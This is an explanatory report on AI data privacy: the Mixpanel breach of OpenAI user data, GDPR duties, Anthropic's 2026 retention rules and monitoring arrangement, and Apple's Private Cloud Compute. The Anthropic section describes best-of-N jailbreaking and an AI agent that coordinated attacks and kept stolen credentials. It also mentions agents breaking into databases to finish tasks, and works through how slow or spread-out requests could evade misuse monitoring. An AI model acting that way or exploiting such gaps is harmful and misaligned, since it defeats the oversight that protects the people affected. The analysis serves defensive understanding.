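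Analytics code often records page titles too, and on a chat site the title may describe the conversation. A class action in California alleges that OpenAI put tracking code from Meta and Google in ChatGPT and that both companies received users' sensitive queries, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026). OpenAI says the Mixpanel incident involved no chats.

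### The intrusion and the disclosures

Mixpanel says in *Our response to a recent security incident* that it detected a smishing (text-message phishing) campaign on 8 November 2025. It does not explain how the messages gave the intruder access, but an employee may have entered a password on a fake login page, because Mixpanel replaced compromised credentials and reset every employee's password.

OpenAI gives a different date, 9 November, for when Mixpanel learned that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. Both dates could be right if Mixpanel noticed the text messages a day before it noticed the theft. Neither company says when the attacker first got in.

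Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating the incident, but neither company has published the date it did so. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen dataset on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the incident the next day. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*, Mixpanel made its own announcement on 27 November and gave no technical details about the intrusion.

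The dataset may have included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations (city, state and country), operating systems, browsers, referring websites, and organisation or user IDs. OpenAI says the dataset did not include chats, API requests, records of API use, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs. OpenAI also says the dataset contained no session tokens, which keep a user logged in and would have let a thief into an account without a password.

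OpenAI has not published the number of people affected. *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) refers to thousands of users. Mixpanel says the incident affected a "limited number" of its customers. The company has more than 11,000 corporate customers, according to *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025).

On 19 December, OpenAI revised its description of the victims to include some ChatGPT users who had sent requests to its help centre or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI calls this a clarification and says it had already notified these people with everyone else. But the original announcement, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* preserves, said that ChatGPT users "were not impacted". A ChatGPT user who read only the first version and missed the direct notice would have been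 falsely reassured for more than three weeks.

OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services during the investigation and then stopped using it altogether. It also began wider security reviews of its other vendors. Sending the same data fields to a new analytics company would create the same risk, and OpenAI has not said whether it now sends fewer fields.

### What the statistics needed

OpenAI says it used Mixpanel to understand how people used its API product and to improve its services. It has not published the questions its analysts asked, so the last two columns below are based on a judgement about ordinary web analytics.

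| Exposed field | Use in analytics | What would usually be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Name | None | Leave it out |
| Email address | Contacting users, which OpenAI can do from its own records | Leave it out, or send a label such as "company" or "university" |
| City, state and country | Comparing use between regions | Country |
| Operating system and browser | Finding pages that fail on one browser | The same information |
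| Referring website | Seeing which links bring developers to the site | The site's name without the full page address |
| Organisation and user IDs | Counting companies and people, and recognising them when they return | Random identifiers used only for analytics |

Retention, one of the standard measures, shows why an analyst needs an identifier but not an identity:

retention in week n = (first-week visitors who also visited in week n) / (first-week visitors)

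If 1,000 people visit in the first week and 400 of them return in the fourth, retention is 40%. To calculate this, Mixpanel has to link visits made by the same person. The result is the same whether it identifies people by name or by number.

European law calls this kind of restraint data minimisation, which means collecting and sharing only the personal data that a purpose requires. It also makes some work slower. If a chart shows that one customer keeps hitting an error but leaves out the customer's email address, an engineer has to look up the identifier in OpenAI's own records before she can write to the customer, and she may need someone's permission to do so.

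### Random identifiers and hashed addresses

A pseudonymous identifier is a code that stands for a person without naming them. OpenAI could give each account a random 128-bit number, keep a private table linking the numbers to the accounts, and send Mixpanel only the numbers. An intruder at Mixpanel would then also have to break into OpenAI to find out who the numbers stood for.

OpenAI's exposed user IDs were codes, but the exposed data also included users' names. Even without the names, an ID that OpenAI also used in support emails or error logs would be a weak pseudonym, because anyone who obtained one of those records could match it to the Mixpanel data. Giving each user a different random ID for each vendor prevents this. OpenAI could also replace the IDs every few months so that nobody could follow one person's visits for years, but then its analysts couldn't measure user retention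 over longer periods.

Some companies send a hash of the email address instead. If the hash doesn't use a secret key, a thief with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the stolen data. Hashing patients' names in traces has the same weakness. Advertising companies match their customer lists with one another in the same way.

Hashing a list takes

time = number of addresses / hashes per second

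Modern graphics cards can calculate more than a billion hashes a second with the common SHA-256 function. At a billion a second, a thief could test 5 billion email addresses in five seconds. Many work addresses are also easy to guess. Combining 1,000 first names with 10,000 surnames in three common ways gives 30 million candidates at any one company, which would take 0.03 seconds to test.

Adding a different random salt to each person's address before hashing would slow the thief down, but not by enough if the salts were stored with the hashes. The thief would have to hash the whole list again for every person. For 100,000 people and 5 billion addresses, that is 5 × 10^14 hashes, or about six days on the same card. Checking whether one particular person was in the data would take only 100,000 hashes and a fraction of a second.

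### One record before and after

Suppose a developer at the software company in the clinic example manages its account on OpenAI's site. This invented record has the same fields as the stolen dataset.

| Field | Before minimisation | After minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Ingrid Solheim | Not sent |
| Email address | ingrid.solheim@clinic-software.example | Not sent |
| Location | Bergen, Vestland, Norway | Norway |
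| Browser and system | Chrome on macOS | Chrome on macOS |
| Referring website | The address of a page about the company's clinic project | The name of the site that hosts the page |
| Organisation ID | org-58213 | Random number |
| User ID | user-70466 | Random number |

A phisher with the first record could write to Solheim at work, address her by name and pose as OpenAI's security team. The message could include her real organisation ID and mention a login from Bergen, details that she might expect only OpenAI to know. If she typed an API key into a fake page, the thief could use OpenAI's models at her company's expense. The whole dataset would also give phishers a list of likely targets, since most people who use a developer site probably have access to API keys.

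OpenAI warned users about such messages, said that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes, and recommended multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. This protects the account well, but an API key normally works without a second factor, so the extra login check would not help a developer who had handed over a key. OpenAI did not recommend replacing keys, which was reasonable because the intruder had not obtained any, but anyone who later fell for a phishing message would need to replace theirs.

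A phisher who obtains the minimised record has no name and no address to write to. But the record still describes Solheim's visit, and someone who knows other facts about her might recognise it as hers. If the dataset had 400 Norwegian accounts, perhaps 120 would use Chrome on a Mac, and 12 of those might be in Bergen. Removing the city would then leave Solheim among 120 people instead of 12.

### Claims in American courts

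At least one customer says someone tried to use the stolen data. Rankiteo's *OpenAI and Mixpanel*, a summary of a Bloomberg Law report, describes a lawsuit by Zebraline Group, which linked a social-engineering attempt (an attempt to trick someone into giving access or information) to the breach. A federal judge dismissed the company's claims but let it refile the negligence claim. The summary is a weak source, and its accompanying data wrongly dates the breach to August 2024.

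Another suit ended without a ruling on who was responsible. Jon Woodard, a Californian, sued OpenAI and Mixpanel on 1 December 2025. The law firm Alston & Bird writes that OpenAI tried to move the dispute to individual arbitration under its terms of use, while Mixpanel argued that the plaintiffs were OpenAI's customers, not its own. The plaintiffs dropped the case before answering either argument. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI User Drops Privacy Class Action Over Mixpanel Data Breach* (2026) reports that the dismissal was without prejudice, so Woodard could sue again.

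Mixpanel's argument illustrates a difficulty for users, who never chose the company and had no contract with it. Many had probably never heard of it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR, places duties directly on both controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. OpenAI was presumably the controller here and Mixpanel the processor. OpenAI has not said how many of the affected users were in Europe, but its API has customers there, so the GDPR very probably covered some of the data.

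A controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection, and it must have a binding contract with each one. The contract must state what data the processor will handle, for what purpose and for how long. It must also require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential, allow audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The processor needs the controller's written permission before passing the data to another processor.

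Both companies must also provide security appropriate to the risk, and the GDPR lists pseudonymisation and encryption among the possible measures. By default, the controller may process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. Usage statistics do not seem to have required names, but a regulator would first have to find out whether OpenAI used the names for anything else.

After a breach, the processor must tell the controller "without undue delay". The controller must then notify the data protection authority, where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the controller takes longer, it must explain why. It can send an incomplete notice first and add details later. Failure to notify can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover. If the risk to people is high, the controller must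 also tell them directly.

According to Recording Law's online guide *GDPR Data Breach Notification*, the controller becomes "aware" of a breach, and its 72 hours start, when it receives the processor's notice, not when the processor discovers the breach. European regulators also allow a controller a short investigation to establish with reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The processor doesn't get extra time to assess the risk before it tells the controller, because that assessment is the controller's job.

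If OpenAI first became reasonably certain of the breach when it received the dataset on 25 November, it had until 28 November to notify an authority. But if Mixpanel had told OpenAI on 10 November that someone had exported OpenAI users' data, the 72-hour period would have ended on 13 November, almost two weeks before the public announcement. A vaguer message that Mixpanel was investigating suspicious activity might not have started the 72-hour period, though OpenAI would then have had to find out promptly whether its data was involved.

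It is also unclear whether Mixpanel warned OpenAI "without undue delay". It held the dataset for 16 days after 9 November before giving OpenAI a copy. That would be easier to defend if it had warned OpenAI in the first day or two and spent the rest of the time working out which records the intruder had taken. A first warning a week or more after the discovery would be much harder to justify.

OpenAI's public announcement on 26 November doesn't show whether it met its own deadline, which was for notifying an authority. Neither company's statement mentions notifying a European authority. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't need to notify one, since it warned users that criminals could use the data for phishing. The companies also haven't said whether Mixpanel deleted or returned OpenAI's remaining data when the contract ended.

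## Who may read stored conversations: abuse monitoring, retention and Anthropic's 2026 safeguards

OpenAI could have left names out of its usage statistics without losing much. It is harder to reduce the data used for abuse monitoring, because the evidence of misuse is usually in the conversations themselves. To catch a criminal using its model, an AI provider has to let a person or program examine what customers wrote. If the provider keeps the text for this purpose, an intruder can steal it, a court can demand it and the provider's staff may be able to read it.

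In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, and business customers with zero data retention had to accept this to use those models. In November, it began letting eligible customers hold the records in their own cloud accounts, where software still scans them for misuse.

### Why screening single requests is not enough

A provider can screen each request as it arrives and store nothing. This catches someone who openly asks for help with a weapon but is much weaker against someone who spreads the work over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping the model will answer one.

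Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. A thief with a bank's API key may send requests that look ordinary individually, and the change is visible only when they are compared with the bank's earlier traffic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

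A simple calculation shows how much the earlier requests can add. Suppose each request an attacker sends is 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user. If the requests are independent, then by Bayes' rule

odds after n requests = odds before × 1.2^n

If one user in 100,000 is an attacker, a single request raises the odds that a given user is an attacker only to 1.2 in 100,000. After 80 requests, the odds are about 22 to 1 that the user is an attacker, assuming the requests are independent. Requests from one person rarely are, so a real monitoring system would need more than 80.

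But this calculation needs only a running score for each account, so the provider could update the score and delete the text. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero data retention. The case for keeping text is that a score records only how each request looked when it arrived. It can't show that 300 requests were versions of the same question, or that three harmless-looking programs fit together into a working attack. Investigators who learn of a new method also can't search old scores for it.

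The filters on single requests also have weaknesses. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its filters against biological weapons. According to Anthropic's published safety roadmap, its own automated attack system then matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and took 24 to 48 hours where the outsiders had taken weeks or months. Anthropic rightly reports this as a success for its testing, but an attacker with a similar system could presumably search for gaps just as fast.

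### What Anthropic keeps

The 30-day rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models, so far the Mythos and Fable models from version 5 onwards. A Fable model is the same underlying model as the Mythos of the same version, with extra safeguards. The main arrangements for business customers using these or other models through Anthropic's API are as follows.

| Arrangement | Where the conversation is stored | Usual period | Who may review it |
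|---|---|---|---|
| Older zero data retention (not normally available for Covered Models) | Nowhere, once the customer has the answer | None | Nobody, unless an automated system flags it |
| 30-day retention | At Anthropic | 30 days | A small group of approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | 30 days | Automated systems; the customer's staff follow up alerts |

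Zero data retention isn't available for personal Claude accounts or for the ordinary chat window in Claude's Team and Enterprise plans. A doctor who pastes a referral letter into her personal account therefore has less protection than a receptionist using the clinic's software, if the software company has a zero data retention agreement.

The rules for API customers with no special arrangement are less clear. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except with Covered Models. But it also refers these customers to a separate commercial policy, and the setting that turns on 30-day storage is called "Standard data retention". A software company should check its contract before telling a clinic that Anthropic keeps nothing.

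Zero data retention also excludes some features. If the software company uploads the referral letter through Anthropic's file service, the letter stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, which process many requests together, for 29 days, and data from its code-running tool for up to 30 days. The older arrangement doesn't generally block these features, so a developer can switch one on without noticing that the agreement doesn't cover its data. Prompt caching is allowed, and Anthropic holds the cached keys and values in memory until they expire.

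An American clinic might do better with Anthropic's arrangement for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The arrangement lets Anthropic keep patient data, but requires it to protect the data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The API also returns an error for most requests that use features the agreement doesn't cover, which helps catch developers' mistakes. The clinic still has to keep patient details out of the templates that set the format of an answer, because Anthropic caches those separately without the same protection.

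The longest retention periods are for corporate compliance, not for catching criminals. Anthropic offers companies a compliance service that lets them see records of how their staff use Claude. The service keeps an activity record for six years. By default, it also keeps transcripts from programs such as Claude Code on employees' machines for the same period, unless zero data retention applies to those sessions. Six years is 73 times as long as the 30-day period that caused the protests. Companies can set a shorter period for the transcripts, and should do so if they have no legal need to keep old ones.

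### Who may open a conversation

For Covered Models under the 30-day rule, Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read stored conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open one, and only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it for possible harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress, and Meta's employee recordings needed these same controls.

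A flag also changes how long the conversation lasts. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days, but may keep flagged ones for up to two years, about 24 times as long. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations a day and the system flags one in 1,000. At any time Anthropic would hold about

10,000 × 30 = 300,000

recent conversations and up to

10 × 730 = 7,300

flagged ones. The second group is much smaller but probably more sensitive. False flags are most likely to fall on people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as a security engineer who is testing her employer's network or a scientist who studies a dangerous virus.

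Anthropic also keeps data for longer when the law requires it, so a court order to preserve evidence can override its promise to delete after 30 days. Zero data retention gives better protection here because it leaves no stored conversation to hand over.

Outsiders have few ways to check any of this. Anthropic has an accredited certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate shows that outside assessors reviewed this management system, but not that anyone tried to open a customer's conversation without permission or tested whether the access log would record the attempt. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive logs of access to their data, which gives them better evidence than a certificate.

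### From 30 days to the customer's own cloud

The retention rule followed several months of internal work. Anthropic completed a report on data retention on 29 March 2026 and sent it to its leadership. On 5 May it announced a major project to change its practices for some future models, and the rule took effect on 9 June.

Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as quoted in Metz's November Bloomberg article, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

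In August, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a safety monitoring system that does not retain customers' prompts and answers (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* adds that Anthropic's customers had remained unhappy even after the company exempted its latest Opus model from its data retention requirement.

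Many of these customers accepted the reason for storing conversations but could not use a model that required storage. A bank that lets another company hold its data may have to tell its own customers, change contracts and pass internal reviews. Rules may also restrict who can see some of the material, such as privileged legal documents.

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), designed to combine zero data retention with monitoring across many requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 customers helped with the design, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that these were large buyers who chose to advise, not a survey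 of the market.

Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ordinary zero data retention. The public beta opened on 23 November, so for almost twelve weeks Anthropic let them use these models without the stored records it had called necessary in June. It may have judged the risk acceptable because it knew these customers well. But the decision suggests that the 30-day rule was a less fixed safety requirement than it had seemed, and that commercial pressure helped change it.

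### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose a bank uses EFS and one of its developers asks Claude to find a bug in a program. The usual filters check the request as it arrives, and Claude answers. The system then writes an encrypted record to storage that the bank rents from Amazon or Google, and promptly deletes its temporary copy. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), based partly on Anthropic's technical documentation, reports that this record may include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning.

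Automated software later scans the stored records for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into a database to finish a task. If it finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert includes details such as the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the flagged conversations. It contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team can feed these alerts into the software it already uses to track threats.

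Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told Bloomberg that Anthropic gets an alert too but cannot open the related conversations. Anthropic also receives some data about the monitoring, and the customer reports its findings to Anthropic. Anthropic says it does not use the stored records to train models or safety classifiers.

The bank holds the encryption keys, sets the access rules and keeps the audit log. But it must let the scanning software use the keys, because the software has to decrypt the records to analyse them. The bank can log this use and withdraw permission, but the keys do not protect the text while Claude is answering. OpenAI is testing what it calls private inference, which would hide customers' text from OpenAI even at that stage.

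The bank's own staff can't read the records directly either. According to Exame, the system stores them in a sealed format. It could do this by encrypting each record twice, with the provider holding the inner key and the customer the outer one, so that neither could read a record alone. Sealing keeps bank employees from browsing colleagues' conversations. It may also stop customers from collecting the model's reasoning, which would help a competitor train a copy of the model.

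If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, including monitoring, and the data stays in the provider's environment. The bank then depends on Amazon's or Google's rules for staff access instead of Anthropic's.

EFS covers only some uses of Claude. On Anthropic's own platform, it applies to ordinary requests and answers but not to files customers store there. Customers using EFS cannot submit new batch jobs or run Anthropic's hosted agents, which need stored sessions. If the bank supplies its own key, it also loses structured outputs (answers in a guaranteed format) on Covered Models. In September, Anthropic described customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review as separate options, so a company that wants all three should check that each is turned on.

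### What the customer takes on

Help Net Security observed in September that the customer's security team would now have to deal with the alerts. The workload depends on the false alarm rate, which Anthropic's announcement doesn't give. If a bank has 200,000 conversations a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000, the team gets 20 false alerts, which take ten hours to review at half an hour each. At one in 1,000, they take 100 hours a day, enough work for about a dozen people, and a team that size may start closing alerts without reading them.

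Anthropic hopes to automate more of this work. By January 2027, it aims to have a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. The system would at first cover only possible cyberattacks on some of its products. But Anthropic said in its September announcement that people are still useful for confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms.

An alert is hard to check without the text of the conversation. Abdullahi writes that the customer's team reviews the flagged transcripts, while Exame reports that the team cannot read the sealed records. Both could be right if the bank keeps its own readable copy of each conversation, in an application log or a tracing tool, and uses the identifying number to find it. The bank would then hold the same text in two places, and an intruder would target the readable copy. A bank without such a copy would know which conversation triggered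 the alert but might have to ask the employee what happened.

An alert without text can still reveal confidential information. A flag for biological weapons research on a law firm's account could show that the firm has taken on a vaccine maker as a client. Safety Cases therefore need their own access limits, particularly if they go into software that the whole security department can search.

### Attacks that could slip through

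Anthropic argued in June that it had to store conversations long enough to connect related requests. Help Net Security noted that the company had not shown why this required 30 days, or said how far back the monitoring looks. The Bloomberg article partly answers the question of how far back, since EFS customers still have to keep records for 30 days. The Stack had reported that these customers could store the records under their own retention policies, which would be consistent with the Bloomberg article if 30 days is the minimum.

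An attacker who knows the retention period can avoid detection by working more slowly. In the earlier calculation, 80 requests within 30 days gave odds of about 22 to 1 that the user was an attacker. If the attacker spreads those requests evenly over 240 days, only ten fall in any 30-day period. Since 1.2^10 is about 6.2, the odds drop to 6.2 in 100,000, or roughly one in 16,000, which no security team would investigate. A longer retention period would make this tactic slower and less attractive, but it would also leave more stored text to steal.

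Turow also told Bloomberg that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data. If each scan takes 15 minutes and covers the whole store, it could find a pattern that built up over weeks. If each scan covers only 15 minutes of conversations, it would miss that pattern unless the software carries findings from one scan to the next.

Customer storage also makes it harder to detect an attacker who uses several companies' accounts. Someone with keys stolen from ten banks leaves a tenth of the evidence in each bank's storage. Under the June rule, Anthropic could have compared all the evidence it held. With EFS, it receives alerts and monitoring data, so it may be able to connect the activity at different banks once alerts appear, but each bank's share of the evidence may be too small to trigger an alert. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement whether the software compares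 activity across customers.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim. A bank whose key has been stolen has a strong reason to read the alert and cancel the key. The arrangement works less well if the customer, or a senior person in its security team, is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the suspect. Someone with full control of the storage account might also delete the records. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which organisations can join and by receiving its own copy of the alert. It could suspend an account in response, but without seeing what the account had been used for.

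### Records that outlast the promise

Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear whether the company can keep flagged conversations under EFS. Anthropic says it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them, even with zero data retention. EFS is one of its zero data retention arrangements, so the exception, read literally, covers it. But Anthropic also says that under EFS it keeps no copy once the data has moved to the customer's storage, and that its staff can't open the conversations.

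The two statements would be compatible if the exception applied only to the filters that check a request as it arrives, and the later scans worked only on the customer's copy. A flagged request could then stay with Anthropic for two years even though the customer believed all its text was in its own account. Customers who handle legal or medical material should have the contract state which flags, if any, let Anthropic keep the text, and who may read it.

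EFS also changes who has to answer a legal demand. Under the older zero data retention, neither Anthropic nor the customer necessarily had a copy of a conversation shortly after it ended. With EFS, a sealed copy stays in the customer's cloud account for at least 30 days. An opponent in a lawsuit could ask a court to make the customer preserve that copy, and the customer might have to suspend automatic deletion while lawyers argued over whether anyone could unseal it.

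## Keeping data from the operator itself: Apple's Private Cloud Compute and confidential computing

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards give customers the keys to their stored conversations, but these keys don't protect text while the model is processing it. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to keep even its own staff from reading text at that stage. PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers, that need a larger model than the device can run.

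### Why the server needs readable text

A model can't calculate meaningful results from data under ordinary encryption. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the user can open. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, explains that this is still too slow for large models in the cloud. Private Cloud Compute therefore decrypts each request on the server.

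On an ordinary server, administrators could then read the request. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's post introducing the service, describes how this can happen without bad intentions. A load balancer, which spreads requests across servers, might record thousands of requests while someone is looking for a fault. An engineer who backs up a server during an outage could accidentally copy users' text. Criminals also try to steal administrators' credentials to get the same access. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a new version of a service has started to log prompts.

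### Isolating a task inside the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses the processor to isolate a task from the rest of the machine. Intel's older SGX technology isolates part of a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. Cloud companies call this kind of isolation confidential computing.

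Normally the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, can read all their memory. With TDX, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that no software can read, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. An administrator who controls the hypervisor can't read the memory, and a technician who removes a memory module gets only ciphertext. But the hypervisor still supplies the virtual machine's memory and disk and controls when it runs, so the administrator can shut the machine down and see which parts of memory it uses.

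Large models mostly run on graphics processors, so Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its chips. In this mode, the main processor and the graphics processor encrypt the data they exchange. A typical prompt is only a few kilobytes and the model stays in graphics memory, so encryption should slow a chat down very little. The slowdown is greater if the server keeps moving parts of a large model between the two processors.

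### From measurement to the user's key

Isolation doesn't help if the isolated program sends every prompt to its owner. The user's device therefore needs to know which software is inside the environment before it sends any data. It finds out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware.

Suppose the clinic's receptionist sends the referral letter to a service that uses a TEE. When the server starts, the hardware measures each piece of software before running it:

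m_n = H(m_(n−1), c_n)

Here c_n is the nth piece of software, H is a hash function and m_n is the measurement so far. As in a tamper-evident log, a change to any piece alters the final measurement m.

The software in the environment then creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key inside and gives the public key P to the hardware. The receptionist's computer sends a random number r, and the hardware signs all three values with its own attestation key K:

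report = (m, P, r), signature = Sign(K, report)

The computer checks that the chip maker has certified K, that the signature is valid, that m is on a list of approved software, and that r is the number it just sent, which rules out an old report. If every check passes, it encrypts the letter with a new key k, encrypts k with P, and sends both. Only the environment that holds the private key can recover k and read the letter.

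Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved program logs every prompt, the attestation report will still be genuine. Someone has to inspect the program, and users need a way to check that the server is running the inspected version.

### Apple's five requirements

Apple built PCC on its own chips and a cut-down version of its phone and computer operating systems. It set five requirements for the service.

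| Requirement | What Apple means by it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | Deletion after the answer; new disk encryption keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not just promises | Only approved code can run; load balancers can't decrypt requests |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way around the protection, even in an emergency | No remote shell or debugging tools |
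| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pick out one user without attacking the whole system | Anonymous requests, each encrypted for only a few servers |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that it is in use | A public log that users' devices check |

#### Removing the administrator's access

Engineers usually repair a server through a remote shell, which lets them type commands on it from elsewhere. Apple left the remote shell out of PCC, along with the tools for examining a running program. Staff can't add either later, because each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine.

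Apple also left out general-purpose logging, which lets a program write anything to its log, including whole prompts. A PCC server can send out only measurements and log entries whose format Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance. For example, it might report how long a request took, but none of the request's text.

These limits restrict Apple's staff once the software is running, but Apple could in principle sign a new version with a shell and full logging. The public log is meant to expose such a version.

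#### Making one user hard to target

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker might physically break into a few servers and read what they process. While an outside observer watches, Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacturing, fits a tamper switch and checks the server again when it reaches the data centre. Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who has compromised a few servers from using them to spy on a chosen person.

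Requests pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's network address from Apple. The device must still prove that it is allowed to use PCC, and it does this with a single-use credential based on a blind signature. In simplified form, the device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple

b = m × r^e mod N

where N and e are Apple's public key. Apple signs b with its private key d and returns b^d mod N, which equals m^d × r mod N. The device divides by r to get m^d, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. With the toy values N = 33, e = 3, d = 7, m = 5 and r = 2, the device sends 7, receives 28 and divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can confirm the signature, because 14^3 mod 33 is 5. Apple knows that it signed a 7 for this device, but it can't connect the 7 with the 5 and 14 that turn up later.

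Each device also encrypts its request for only a small group of servers. Suppose there are 10,000 servers and each request goes to a random group of ten. An attacker with one server could decrypt at most one request in 1,000. To have an even chance that a particular request is readable by at least one compromised server, the attacker would need a share c of all the servers such that

1 − (1 − c)^10 = 0.5

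which gives c = 6.7%, or about 670 servers. The numbers are invented, but they show why Apple expects such an attack to be large enough to notice.

Trail of Bits points out that Apple can remove identifying details from a request's metadata but not from its text. An attacker who controlled one server would not know which device sent the referral letter, but could still read the patient's name in it.

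#### Refusing software that isn't in the public log

Apple publishes the measurement of every PCC software release in an append-only log, so nobody can remove an entry without detection. A user's device compares a server's attested measurement with the log and won't encrypt a request for the server unless it finds a match. If Apple secretly built a version that saved prompts, it would have to add that version to the log, where researchers could see it, or users' devices wouldn't send requests to servers running it.

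Apple promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of its log entry or when an update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A release could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders can examine it. The log would eventually expose a bad release but might not protect the first people to use it.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes what outsiders can do with the software. On a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory, researchers can run a PCC release in a virtual machine, send requests to demonstration models, and modify the software to study it. They can also check that the log is consistent. Apple has published source code for some important parts, including the program that filters logs and the one that checks attestations on users' devices. For the rest, researchers have to work from the compiled program, which takes much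 longer to understand.

Apple pays researchers up to $1 million for reporting a remote attack that lets someone run any code on a server with any permissions, and up to $250,000 for a way to read users' requests outside the protected area. It pays up to $50,000 for an accidental leak caused by a configuration mistake, the kind of error that exposed data at DeepSeek and Meta. But researchers can't use a virtual machine on their own computers to check whether someone has tampered with the hardware in a data centre.

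### PCC on Google's machines and similar services

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company needed Nvidia graphics processors for demanding tasks such as complex reasoning and using other programs. The servers also contain Google's Titan security chip and Intel processors with TDX. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple also developed software for the host, the part of the machine outside the isolated environment, and made this software open source so that outsiders could inspect it.

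Most confidential computing treats the host as hostile and relies on the processor to keep it out. Apple also requires attestation of the host software, because a malicious host can still gather information by observing the isolated machine from outside. It also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the service. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, Apple requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually during that summer's preview.

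Apple has also proposed a scale for comparing such services, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 is an ordinary cloud service that relies mostly on company policy. Level 1 has sealed servers that outsiders can audit, and Level 2 adds public verification and anonymous requests. Level 3 also defends against side channels and tampering in the hardware supply chain. The scale is useful for asking questions about a service, but Apple wrote it, and its top level closely resembles Apple's own design.

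Google's Private AI Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing, both announced in 2025, follow the same general plan, in which the user's device checks an attestation and encrypts the request for an isolated environment. Google's environment runs on its own AI chips. WhatsApp particularly needs isolation because it encrypts messages between users' devices, so summarising them on an ordinary server would give WhatsApp's owner, Meta, text that it otherwise can't read. A company that rents confidential Nvidia processors gets only the isolation and the attestation, and must itself add anonymous requests, restricted logs and a public record of its software.

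### TEE.fail

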